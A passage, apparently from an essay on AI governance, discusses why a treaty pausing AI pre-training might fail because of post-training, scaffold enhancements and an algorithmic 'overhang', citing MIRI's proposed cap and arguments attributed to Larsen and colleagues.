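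If they are right, a treaty that limited only new pre-training would come too late, and so would MIRI's cap without its separate limit on post-training. The main concern would be the best score that existing models can reach with enhancements. Post-training and enhancements would also make each other more valuable, because a model with more training in planning and tool use can follow scaffolds that its predecessor could not.

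Larsen and colleagues also worry about an overhang, in which researchers keep finding better pre-training methods during the pause but cannot use them. If progress continued at sixfold a year for two years, a company that then broke the agreement, or a thief who stole the methods, could train a model as though it had 36 times the compute. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit research on pre-training methods as well. A similar stock of unused gains could build up in scaffolds. Developers would keep improving them for the models they were allowed to run, and the first model past the limit could use all that work at once, including designs too complex for any earlier model.
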